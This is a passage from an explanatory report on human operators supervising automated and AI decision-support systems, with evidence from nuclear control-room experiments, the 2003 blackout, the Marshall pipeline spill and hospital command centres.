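Operators' attention may lapse during monitoring because the task is so dull that their minds wander. Another explanation is that sustained watching is tiring, as Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). Kale, Rohács and Rohács similarly argue in *Operators' Load Monitoring and Management* (2020) that moving from active control to passive monitoring reduces operators' task load but increases their mental load. Operators need more to do if the cause is boredom, but if it is strain, they need more breaks, and extra tasks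 could make things worse.

Control-room operators also take calls, write logs and talk to colleagues, so Mackworth's test may exaggerate the problem. One possible remedy is to have operators occasionally do some of the work themselves, as in the flight simulation described earlier.

### Tests in simulated nuclear control rooms

Nuclear operators have written procedures for most faults, but they have to find the right one and work through many checks that turn out to be unnecessary. Hsieh and colleagues (2012) built a tool for identifying abnormal operating procedures, which cover faults that have not yet become emergencies. The tool compares the plant's symptoms with a database and suggests likely procedures. Graduate students acting as operators decided faster, made fewer errors and had a lower mental workload with the tool. The researchers did not measure situation awareness. A companion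 paper, *Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures*, also reports easier diagnosis and fewer errors, but it may not be independent evidence.

Kang and Lee (2022) developed the Emergency Guidance Intelligent System (EGIS) for the first minutes after a reactor shuts down. The existing procedure has operators check 71 devices and readings, mostly to confirm that the safety systems have started. EGIS checks them all at once and lists only those that need action. In one simulated coolant leak, a pump failed to start, and EGIS showed the operator just that problem. Across four scenarios, the number of tasks fell from 71 to between zero and three.

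No operators took part in this test, so it didn't measure time, errors or workload. Kang and Lee also point out that the 71 checks help operators understand the state of the plant. EGIS removes those checks, so it may reduce that understanding.

Kang and Lee (2024) describe their later experiments in *Insights from Human Performance Experiments Integrating Operator Support Systems in Emergency Situations*. In the first, 17 nuclear engineering students carried out the initial response to an accident and diagnosed it, nine using paper procedures and eight using EGIS.

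| | Paper procedures | EGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the initial response | 15 min 21 s | 2 min 47 s |
| Steps missed, whole group | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 2 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| Workload, Modified Cooper-Harper scale (1 to 10, lower is better) | 5.8 | 1.9 |

The EGIS group gave significantly better ratings on four of the six NASA-TLX scales: mental demand, performance, effort and frustration. But participants worried that the system could reduce their overall awareness of the plant.

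In *Development and Initial Evaluation of a Prototype Dynamic Emergency Operating Procedure System*, Kang, Koo and Lee (2025) tested a version that covers more of the emergency. Seven graduate students dealt with a coolant leak using paper procedures, the EGIS task list alone, and the full system, which also shows how faults affect the plant's safety functions.

| | Paper procedures | Task list only | Full EGIS |
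|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 24 min 8 s | 13 min 16 s | 12 min 30 s |
| Workload, Modified Cooper-Harper scale | 5.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 12.9 | 23.3 | 27.7 |
| Score on questions about plant readings (1 is perfect) | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The task list accounted for nearly all of the time saved. The extra displays may have been more useful for awareness, since participants scored significantly better than with paper on questions about plant readings only when they had the full system. In the formaldehyde experiment, by contrast, participants with the AI tool scored lower on such questions. A display that explains the plant's condition may make up for some of what operators no longer learn from the checks, but seven students are too few to confirm this. Kang and colleagues also don't report the order of the runs, so practice may have affected the results.

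Kang and Lee, in *Conceptual design of dynamic emergency operating procedural system for NPPs*, report errors from what appears to be the same experiment. Participants made eight errors with paper and none with EGIS, but the researchers could observe 36 steps per person with paper and only six with EGIS. On the six steps observed in both conditions, participants made two errors with paper and none with EGIS. If each error had been equally likely to occur in either condition, both would have occurred with paper about a quarter of the time.

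The EGIS experiments compare the system with paper procedures. Some modern plants already have computerised procedures, so the improvement over current practice there may be smaller. Kang and Lee also assume that a separate AI model has diagnosed the accident correctly, so participants had little reason to check the diagnosis. The experiments were therefore a better measure of the work EGIS removes than of the checking it might add.

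More automation doesn't always reduce workload further. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) had students supervise an automated emergency procedure in two ways. Under management by consent, the system acted when the student told it to. Under management by exception, it mostly worked by itself, and the student could intervene.

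The 35 students in the NASA-TLX comparison rated their workload at an average of 22 out of 100 under consent and 25 under exception, which was not a significant difference. They felt significantly more time pressure under exception (28 against 19), perhaps because the system set the pace. But they also reacted about a fifth faster to a secondary task under exception, which suggests that they had more attention to spare.

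*Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared degrees of automation for controlling a steam generator. Operation by consent and a higher degree of automation gave the best overall results. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a display meant to reduce the reading that advice requires. The display always shows the most likely diagnosis, and operators can open the alternatives, the reasons and the time left before the reactor shuts down. The paper covers only the design, so the display's effect on workload is unknown.

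Results from students may not carry over to licensed crews, who know the plant and share the work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) used such crews in a full nuclear simulator to test the common claim that the degree of automation predicts workload, awareness and performance. They considered the evidence for this claim weak for complex work.

### A production-line study

In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) studied three experienced press operators from a car factory. Each operator dealt with the same four faults at a simulated control panel, using each of two versions of an AI system. One version showed only warnings and error codes, while the other added likely causes, signs of the system's confidence and suggested repairs.

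Apak measured response time, accuracy, NASA-TLX workload and trust, but reports no scores. He writes that operators worked harder to understand the plain warnings and that their trust in that version varied more. There were only three operators, so one unusual person could produce this pattern. The operators might also have recognised the faults the second time, and he doesn't report which version came first.

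The paper also claims that workload falls as automation increases, while operators become worse at handling unusual situations. The experiment can't support this, because it varied the explanation, not the level of automation. One table lists workload as higher with unexplained AI than with manual work, although the operators never tried manual work.

Researchers can still use the method to find questions for a larger study. For instance, operators were sceptical of output that didn't fit the normal running of the line, and spent time evaluating it. Apak calls the study exploratory and acknowledges that the differences between the two versions are not statistically validated. To estimate the effect on workload, researchers would need many more operators, different but equally difficult faults for each version, and a balanced order in which operators use the versions.

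### Support that adapts to the operator

Adaptive support adjusts its help to the operator's workload. In a quiet period, it might prompt the operator for a diagnosis before showing its own. During an alarm flood, it might show only the most urgent recommendation.

The simplest way to estimate workload is to count the tasks waiting. Software could then refer fewer cases to the operator as the queue grows. But two routine alarms may take less effort than one unfamiliar fault, so researchers also look for signs of workload in the body. All of these signs have other causes:

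- Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in dim light.
- Heart rate rises under pressure, but also after coffee or a walk across the room.
- Electrodes on the scalp pick up brain activity, but also blinks and jaw movements.

The signals don't always match what operators report. In the 2024 EGIS experiment, workload ratings differed greatly between the two groups, but Kang and Lee found no significant difference in their eye movements. The signals can also vary from person to person. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators* describes a fatigue monitor tested on 23 male students with an average age of about 20. The researchers warn that it may not work for licensed operators, whose fitness and nervous responses differ.

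Measuring workload in a real control room avoids this problem, but researchers cannot choose which situations the operators face. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* measured workload during live operations, on the grounds that the work was too complex and collaborative to reproduce in a laboratory.

If operators are rarely overloaded, most overload signals may be false even when the detector is fairly accurate, as with alerts about rare faults. Each false signal could change the screen unnecessarily.

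Software that adjusts its help to the operator's workload can switch back and forth. Extra help lowers the workload, the software withdraws the help, and the workload rises again. Designers can reduce this by setting a higher workload threshold for adding help than for removing it, or by letting the operator decide when to switch.

### Giving each operator more to supervise

An employer may use the time saved to give each operator more work. In the example above, advice cuts the operator's work from 40 minutes an hour to 16. If the employer then makes the operator's area two and a half times as large, the operator will have 20 cases an hour and be busy for 40 minutes again. This gives the operator enough to do, and may appeal to railways that are short of dispatchers. But if the advice becomes unavailable, each hour's 20 cases will take 100 minutes.

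Schreck and colleagues compared students who worked alone under management by consent with students in an earlier experiment who worked in crews of three without automation. Those working alone reported a lower overall workload (22 against 31) but about the same mental demand. However, the crews had to talk to each other, and the two experiments arranged the steps differently. The comparison doesn't show that one operator with automation could safely replace three.

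*A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) describes a control room staffed by three reactor operators, a secondary-loop operator and a supervisor, where one operator can control two or more reactors. Xiao and colleagues used their computer model of human thinking to estimate how an emergency would affect three operators in a control room for two reactors. One operator scored the maximum of 100 for mental demand, time pressure and effort, while the other two scored only 20 for time pressure. These scores are predictions, not measurements, but they suggest that planning staffing around the crew's average workload could leave one person with far too much to do.

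## Taking over when the advice is wrong or stops

When a decision support system stops or gives wrong advice, the operator has to make decisions or control the process without its help. Researchers call this a takeover. A takeover is safe only if the operator can finish it before the process causes harm, and an operator who has relied on good advice for months may be slow to start.

### How long a takeover takes

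In a takeover, the operator notices that something is wrong, works out the state of the process, chooses an action and carries it out, then waits for the process to respond. The operator succeeds if

noticing + understanding + choosing + acting + process response < time before harm.

Suppose the main nitrogen supply to the formaldehyde plant's methanol tank fails shortly after the support tool has frozen. The pressure reaches its critical limit in about eight minutes, and the backup supply takes two minutes to start. A pressure alarm sounds after about a minute, but the tool's screen still shows no problem, and the operator takes a while to stop believing it. The times below are invented.

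| Step | Tool freezes without a sign | Screen shows that the tool has stopped | Same, and the operator has practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 3 min | 1.5 min | 1.5 min |
| Understand the state of the tank | 2.5 min | 2.5 min | 1.5 min |
| Choose an action | 1 min | 1 min | 0.5 min |
| Carry it out | 0.5 min | 0.5 min | 0.5 min |
| Wait for the backup supply | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
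| Total | 9 min | 7.5 min | 6 min |
| Time to spare | None (1 min late) | 0.5 min | 2 min |

The last two steps take 2.5 minutes regardless of the operator's skill, so the operator has at most 5.5 minutes after the supply fails to decide. These invented times are not unusually slow, since students without the AI tool took six minutes on average to make their main adjustment in the simulated supply failure.

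Wrong advice can delay an operator more than missing advice. If the real tool had not corrected its mistaken first diagnosis in that scenario, an operator might have entered a new nitrogen setting and watched for a minute to see whether the pressure recovered, which is more time than the operator in the middle column can spare.

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers on how people work with automation. It reports that people take longer to resume control when they are multitasking, and may also take longer when they feel no time pressure. An operator whose frozen screen shows a healthy plant has no reason to hurry.

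An employer can't assume that a process is safe just because a person can overrule the software. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop" for this reason. They want designers to specify what the person can see, when the person can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why taking over may get harder as automation improves. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be rare and difficult. Operators used to prepare for the difficult tasks by doing the easy ones every day, and automation takes that practice away.

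An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new output with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so a once-skilled operator who has only watched the plant for a long time may control it like a beginner. Clumsy control also makes faults harder to diagnose, because a swinging temperature could be caused by the operator or by broken equipment.

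Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have that experience.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. The operator in the tank example has two and a half minutes, but Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

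Bainbridge did not think operators could solve the problem by checking the computer's decisions. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge was writing mainly about automatic control, which leaves operators less to do than advice does. Operators who receive advice still open the valves and change the settings, so their manual skills should last longer, but they do less of the diagnosis and planning. She warns that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants with the AI tool had lower SPAM scores, which fits this warning, although a one-hour session can't show a loss of skill.

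Her paper is an argument based on earlier research and gives no estimate of how quickly operators lose their skills. Vu and colleagues also list the loss of process knowledge through inactivity as a long-term effect of automation. Employers still have little basis for deciding whether operators need unaided practice every shift or every three months.

### What happens when automation fails in experiments

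Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, and studied what happened when it failed. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with lower situation awareness. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while working with the system. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had become passive, receiving answers instead of working them out. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

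In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues found that people perform better with more automation while it works, but worse when it fails. They defend this broader pattern in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It is called the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when software takes over later stages of a task or does more at each stage.

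Few of the experiments reported the sizes of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each measure. A value of +1 means the measure always rose as automation increased, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
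| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Results differed considerably between experiments, which the averages don't show. People with more automation did worse in only five of the nine experiments in which the automation failed. Four experiments found no loss of awareness, and two found a gain.

The harm was greatest when designers went from automating the analysis of information (a forecast) to automating the choice of action (a recommendation). In experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This is limited evidence against recommendations, because only two of those experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group.

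Most of the 18 experiments also used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) did not find this pattern in simulator experiments with licensed nuclear crews. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, and they coped with failures about equally well at every level. Jamieson and Skraaning believe complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to a power plant.

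Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong failure. A valve in the plant failed, while the automation, a computerised procedure system, worked throughout. One could reasonably expect a tool that helps crews manage faults to help with a faulty valve.

They also criticise how the experimenters measured awareness. The questions covered which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

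Both results could be right. More automation may help trained crews when the plant fails and the software works, and harm them when the software fails. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* found that rail signalling participants with more automation reported less workload during disruption as well as in normal running. This fits the suggested benefit, but doesn't show how they would have managed if they had lost the automation. To test the suggested harm, researchers would have to take a support system away from trained crews, or make it give wrong advice, during an upset. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

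### The 2003 blackout

Accident investigations cover trained staff and real consequences, but each describes only one chain of events. On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and into Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), which officially investigated the failure, estimated that it affected about 50 million people and concluded that it could have been prevented.

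The trouble began in the area of the Ohio utility FirstEnergy. *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, the interim report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, states that an operator there was already concerned about low voltage at 13:13 and asked for help raising it. According to BTW Media's summary of the official chronology, FirstEnergy's alarm and logging software failed at about 14:14, and the first high-voltage line failed at 15:05 after touching a tree. More lines failed over the next hour, and the remaining ones had to carry their power, until the failures spread faster than anyone could stop them.

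The alarm software had therefore been down for 51 minutes when the first of these lines failed. The operators didn't know, because they saw no new alarms, as they would on a quiet afternoon. They could not start the takeover steps on time because they had no sign that they needed to take over.

The final report found that FirstEnergy "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. It also found that the company could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. That would have meant cutting off some customers to protect the rest, a hard decision for an operator who believes the grid is healthy.

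Besides the software failure, the Task Force blamed poor tree trimming, an inadequate understanding of the system, and weak support from the organisations that oversaw reliability across the region. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the North American body responsible for grid reliability, traces the causes to the decisions of people and organisations and rejects the explanation that "the alarm processor failed".

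The blackout shows that operators can lose a support system without noticing, and an AI system that monitors a grid could fail the same way. The blackout provides no evidence about wrong recommendations or fading skills, because the software produced alarms rather than recommendations and the operators were already making their own decisions.

### The Marshall pipeline spill

An oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge burst at Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, near the end of a planned shutdown. The alarms worked, but the staff misread them. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that more than 17 hours passed before anyone discovered the rupture.

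Staff in the control room in Edmonton attributed the low pressure to column separation, a gap that forms when part of the liquid in a pipe turns to vapour. Pumping in more oil closes such a gap, but in a burst pipe it pushes more oil out. Enbridge restarted the line twice, and the NTSB's *Marshall, Michigan* (2012) puts the share of the spill from those restarts at 81% of 843,444 gallons. If staff had recognised the rupture before the first restart, about 683,000 gallons would have stayed in the system.

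The mistake was understandable at first. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that this line had had three column separations in the previous 12 months, and quotes a pipeline expert's estimate that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. But each failed restart was new evidence. Suppose staff start with a 1% chance of a rupture, and a restart is 20 times as likely to fail if the pipe has burst. After one failed restart, the chance is

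(1 × 20) ÷ (1 × 20 + 99) = 17%,

and after a second it is about 80%. The calculation treats the two restarts as independent tests, which is generous, but even the first should have been enough to stop the pumping until someone had checked the line.

The staff changed shifts during the 17 hours, which added to the confusion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB report* (2012). An incoming operator who is told "we have column separation" at the handover hears the conclusion but not the doubts about it. The control room learned of the rupture from a phone call at 11:17 the next morning, Canada's National Energy Board reports.

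Enbridge already had a rule to prevent this. In 1991, according to the NTSB account quoted in The Tyee (2012), staff in the same control centre blamed column separation and faulty instruments for the signs of a rupture in Minnesota, and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. Enbridge then set a ten-minute limit on running a line in such conditions. In 2010, staff didn't follow approved procedures. Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB* reports that the NTSB cited inadequate training and described the spill as an "organizational accident".

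The spill shows that staff can hold on to a familiar explanation through hours of contrary evidence. It doesn't show how they would treat a wrong AI recommendation, because no AI system advised the restarts. A tool that learned mainly from the line's recent history might have suggested column separation for the same reason the staff did, which could have made them more certain. A tool that updated its estimate after each restart might have helped. We can't tell from the accident which outcome is more likely.

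### Making a failed system obvious

Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems "fail obviously", because faults are hard to spot when a machine's performance declines gradually, although gradual decline is often praised as a strength in humans. An automatic controller can also hide a fault in the plant. If a tank has a slow leak, the controller keeps the level steady by opening the inlet valve further, and the operator sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore suggests that automation should also watch for unusual movements, such as a valve that keeps opening further.

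The simplest protection against a stopped system is a timer. Suppose the software sends a signal every ten seconds to a separate device, which sounds an alarm if it receives nothing for 30 seconds. This device could have alerted FirstEnergy's operators to a complete stop in the alarm software within a minute. The timer has to run on different equipment, or the same fault may stop both. Bainbridge cites a suggestion that the most important readings should also have directly wired displays, so that operators can still see them if the computer screens fail.

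A timer can't detect software that is running but wrong, but the software can check whether current conditions resemble those its designers prepared it for. If no known fault explains contradictory readings, the formaldehyde tool could show "no diagnosis" instead of the least bad guess. This would help with unfamiliar faults, but not with a wrong diagnosis that happens to fit the readings.

### Early warning of low confidence

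Software can also warn operators early that they may have to step in. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed power-grid assistant that sends an alarm when its confidence in an action is low, so that operators can get involved before they have to decide.

The warning is useful only if it comes early enough. In the tank example, an operator who has to start from nothing needs 7.5 minutes even when the tool stops visibly, so a warning five minutes before harm is too late for a full takeover. An assistant for next-day grid planning can give hours of notice, while one for air traffic control may give only seconds.

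Warnings that the system has low confidence in its advice tend to come in unusual conditions, when operators are busiest. Unnecessary warnings would do the same harm as other false alarms. A warning that names the conflicting readings saves the operator more time than one that gives only a confidence percentage.

### Practice and simulator drills

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A decision-support system can do the equivalent by hiding its recommendation in some cases until the operator has chosen an action. But operators would then make more mistakes. In the earlier example, they made the right decision 80% of the time unaided and 92.3% of the time with advice they checked reasonably well. If the system hid its advice in 5 of every 100 cases, they would make about 0.6 more wrong decisions. Employers can reduce the harm by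 choosing quiet periods and cases in which a mistake causes only a small delay, although practice on easy cases prepares operators less well for hard ones.

Operators can practise the hard cases on simulators. Bainbridge thinks that a very simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that pictures of a control panel can teach some kinds of fault-finding. Operators need a moving simulation to learn to recognise faults that appear as changes over time, and a highly realistic one to learn fast reactions.

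Trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and written procedures don't cover every case, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover a problem. The Marshall staff needed such a strategy, for example deciding before each restart what result would prove their explanation wrong.

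Trainers can also use drills with faulty advice to measure takeover time. They could freeze the screen, feed the system a stale reading, or have it recommend a restart when a pipe has burst, and time each step of the operators' response. The times would show where to spend money. If operators need three minutes to notice that the advice has stopped, a better warning will help more than another day of training in diagnosis.

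Bainbridge's final irony is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training. Operators whose system fails once in five years get almost none of the practice that others get from dealing with alarms every day.

### Fallbacks that need no operator

If a takeover can't be fast enough, the process needs a safe response that doesn't depend on one. Bainbridge's advice varies with the speed of the failure and the cost of stopping:

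- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the process should shut down automatically.
- If operators have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can shut it down themselves.
- If operators have less time, well-rehearsed responses can gain them some, and automatic equipment should carry out any actions they can't fit in.
- If the failure takes only seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't achieve that and the possible harm is unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

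Enbridge's ten-minute rule was a fallback that operators still had to apply. An automatic version would have stopped the pumps and blocked any restart until someone had inspected the line. But if 99 in 100 leak alarms are false, it would also have stopped the line needlessly 99 times for every real leak. By the cost rule for alerts, an automatic stop is worthwhile only if an undetected leak costs more than 99 times as much as a needless stop. A cheaper design could let operators try one restart, then lock the pumps if the pressure didn't recover.

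Some processes can't be stopped safely. An aircraft has to keep flying, and switching off a whole power grid causes the blackout operators are trying to prevent. In these cases, the fallback must keep part of the service running, as FirstEnergy could have done by cutting some of the load around Cleveland. Engineers can automate such cuts, but they have to decide in advance which customers lose power and at what voltage, and a false reading could cut customers off unnecessarily.

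A fallback should also use different sensors and software from the AI tool. An automatic shutdown with its own pressure gauge can still work when a faulty gauge has misled both the tool and the operator.

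## Passing advice from a hospital command centre to the wards

Hospital command centre staff rely on other people to carry out nearly every decision, so they usually have to persuade a ward to act. Ward staff have their own patients and priorities, and often know something the command centre's screens don't show.

In *Evaluating the safety and patient impacts of an artificial intelligence command centre*, McInerney, McCrorie and colleagues (2022) question whether an approach from power stations and oil platforms suits a hospital. Much of a patient's care takes place outside the building. The centre manages people instead of materials, and patients' needs set the pace of work, so nobody can reduce the inflow of patients while the wards catch up.

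### From the patient record to a free bed

Humber River Hospital in Toronto has 722 acute beds and a command centre with a wall of 33 screens. Grosman-Rimon, Wegier and colleagues (2024), in *A command centre implementation before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, report that the centre's software combines data from 12 information systems. Machine-learning models forecast the number of inpatients over the next 48 hours and the demand for cleaners and porters.

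Suppose a hospital has 600 beds and 580 patients at 10 a.m., and expects 70 admissions and 45 discharges by the next morning. Then

patients tomorrow = patients now + expected admissions − expected discharges = 605,

which is five more than it has beds for. The warning reaches the wards as follows:

1. Ward staff record which patients are nearly well enough to go home, and emergency doctors record whom they want to admit. The forecast depends on these entries.
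2. The command centre's screen shows a shortage of five beds.
3. A patient flow manager looks for other patients who might leave today and phones their wards.
4. On each ward, a doctor has to confirm the discharge, the pharmacy has to prepare the medicines, and someone has to arrange transport.
5. A cleaner prepares the bed, and a porter brings the next patient.

The flow manager makes the phone calls, but other people do almost all the other work, including confirmation, medicines, transport and cleaning. If each of these four has a 90% chance of being on time, all four will be on time in only about 66% of cases, so the manager would have to ask for about eight extra discharges to gain five beds. The hospital could lower that number by speeding up its pharmacy, but not by making the forecast more accurate. Humber River seats a homecare manager and a support services supervisor in the centre,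 so the flow manager can settle some of these problems in person.

### From a set of vital signs to the bedside

Hospitals commonly detect deteriorating patients with an early warning score, which gives points for abnormal breathing, blood pressure and other vital signs. The standard score in NHS England is NEWS2. According to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, and produces many false positives. Humber River's deterioration display also uses a score based on vital signs.

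The display can show a new entry within 30 seconds, but someone has to make the entry first. Suppose a nurse measures a low blood pressure at 14:00 and records it at 14:40. A colleague in the command centre sees the score a minute later, reads the patient's record and phones the ward at 14:50. By then the nurse has known about the low blood pressure for 50 minutes and may already have called a doctor. The call is more useful if the ward has overlooked a pattern, for instance because three nurses on successive shifts each recorded a slightly worse reading.

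Humber River gives this job to a senior nurse called the Clinical Expeditor, who is on duty around the clock. The Expeditor checks that ward staff are measuring vital signs as often as the score requires, and that a ward with several high-risk patients has enough nurses. The Expeditor also makes sure someone has told the physician or the rapid-response team, which goes to patients deteriorating outside intensive care. If a phone call isn't enough, the Expeditor can walk to the ward and look at the patient.

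### The Bradford evaluation

Bradford Royal Infirmary in northern England opened a command centre in 2019. Its displays refresh every three minutes and cover hospital capacity, the emergency department, transfers, discharge tasks, the progress of care and deteriorating patients. *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) examined 203,807 emergency admissions there between January 2018 and August 2021, and compared them with 291,018 emergency admissions at the nearby Calderdale and Huddersfield hospitals, which had no command centre.

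The researchers used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to weekly figures and estimates how far they shift when something changes. They divided the period into five phases because the displays were only one part of a larger programme to improve patient flow. The table shows the actual average mortality in each phase and the model's estimates of the change since the first phase, in percentage points.

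| Phase | Mortality, Bradford | Mortality, comparison | Estimated change, Bradford | Estimated change, comparison | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 1.5% | 3.3% | – | – | – |
| Patient-flow programme, from July 2018 | 1.1% | 2.9% | −1.4 | −2.0 | +0.6 (−0.6 to 1.9) |
| Displays introduced, from May 2019 | 1.0% | 2.5% | −1.5 | −2.3 | +0.8 (−0.6 to 2.2) |
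| Centre activated, from December 2019 | 1.7% | 4.3% | −1.3 | −1.3 | 0.0 (−1.2 to 1.3) |
| Staff training resumed, from May 2021 | 1.1% | 2.9% | −2.5 | −3.1 | +0.6 (−1.4 to 2.5) |

Estimated mortality fell significantly at Bradford in every phase, but it also fell at the hospitals without a command centre. None of the differences between Bradford and those hospitals was significant.

The size of the estimated changes also needs careful interpretation. In the last phase, the estimated fall in Bradford's death rate was 2.5 percentage points, although only 1.5% of emergency patients had died there before the programme began. This is possible because the estimate compares the last phase with the rate the model predicted after allowing for earlier trends and the pandemic, rather than with the 1.5% rate. The model used only six months of data from before the programme.

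Mebrahtu and colleagues then analysed the technology separately from the wider programme. Mortality at Bradford fell by 0.5 percentage points after the displays arrived and by 0.3 after the centre opened, but neither change was significant. This is only weak evidence that the displays had no effect, because the interval for the first estimate runs from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 0.3. With the hospital's mortality near 1%, that range includes almost any benefit the displays could plausibly have had.

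Readmissions within 72 hours fell from 8.2% to just under 7% at Bradford, while the comparison hospitals' rate rose from 2.5% to about 5%. But Bradford's fall coincided with the patient-flow programme, ten months before the displays were introduced. From May 2019 onwards, at least half of the estimated difference came from the rise at the other hospitals. That rise was sudden enough that a change in record-keeping might explain some of it. Infections after surgery didn't change significantly at Bradford, and the researchers had no comparison data for them.

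COVID-19 makes the results harder to interpret. The centre opened in December 2019, and the pandemic reached the hospital about three months later, affecting 14 of the 17 months in the activation phase. During those months, both hospitals were cancelling operations and treating a different mix of patients. The researchers adjusted for the pandemic, but because the two events were so close together, an adjustment can also remove some of the centre's effect.

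The reorganisation causes a similar problem, because some staff remembered sharing a room before the displays were in place, and their memories of the dates varied. If the benefit came from working side by side, the model may have placed it in the wrong phase. The team's related study also found no improvement in patient flow at Bradford, and better flow was the main way the centre was supposed to make care safer.

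### Gains at Johns Hopkins and Humber River

Other hospitals report much larger benefits. *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems* (Grosman-Rimon, Li and colleagues, 2023), a review written largely by Humber River staff, collects results from several North American centres. Johns Hopkins in Baltimore opened the first of these centres in 2016.

| Hospital | Measure | Before | After |
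|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | Share of beds occupied | 85% | 92% |
| Johns Hopkins | Emergency patients' wait for a medical bed | 9.7 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Jefferson | Ambulances diverted elsewhere per month | 86 | 7 |
| Jefferson | Time to clean and prepare a room | 115 min | 72 min |

A command centre can influence most of these measures directly by assigning beds or sending cleaners. The shorter waits for a bed at Johns Hopkins are also impressive because the hospital was fuller at the time. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the centre's effect from that of other changes over the same period. A hospital may open a centre after an unusually bad year, when it would probably have improved anyway, and managers often hire staff and rewrite procedures at the same time. Hospitals with disappointing results also have less reason to publish them.

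The Bradford data show how misleading this can be. A comparison within Bradford alone would have found a significant fall in mortality. Subtracting the change at the other hospitals removes it:

effect of the programme = change at Bradford − change at the comparison hospitals = −1.4 − (−2.0) = +0.6.

This subtraction assumes that mortality at both would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Mebrahtu and colleagues note that the comparison hospitals started with much higher mortality and so may have had more room to improve.

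The measured improvement also depends on which years are compared. At Humber River, nine in ten emergency patients who needed a bed got one within 13.0 hours in 2016 and within 16.3 hours in 2017, the year the command centre opened. The figure was 10.6 hours in 2019 and 6.5 in 2020. It fell by 60% from 2017 to 2020, but by 18% from 2016 to 2019. Admissions also dropped in 2020 because of the pandemic. They had recovered by 2021, when the figure was still only 8.0 hours, so lower admissions can't fully explain the shorter waits.

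The evidence on patients' health at Humber River is mixed. The 2023 review reports 2.2 harmful events per 100 patients there, compared with 5.7 at the province's other hospitals. It also reports that Humber River's rate fell after the centre opened, while the provincial rate stayed flat. This comparison is better evidence than a single hospital's before-and-after figures, though Humber River may differ from the other hospitals in many ways.

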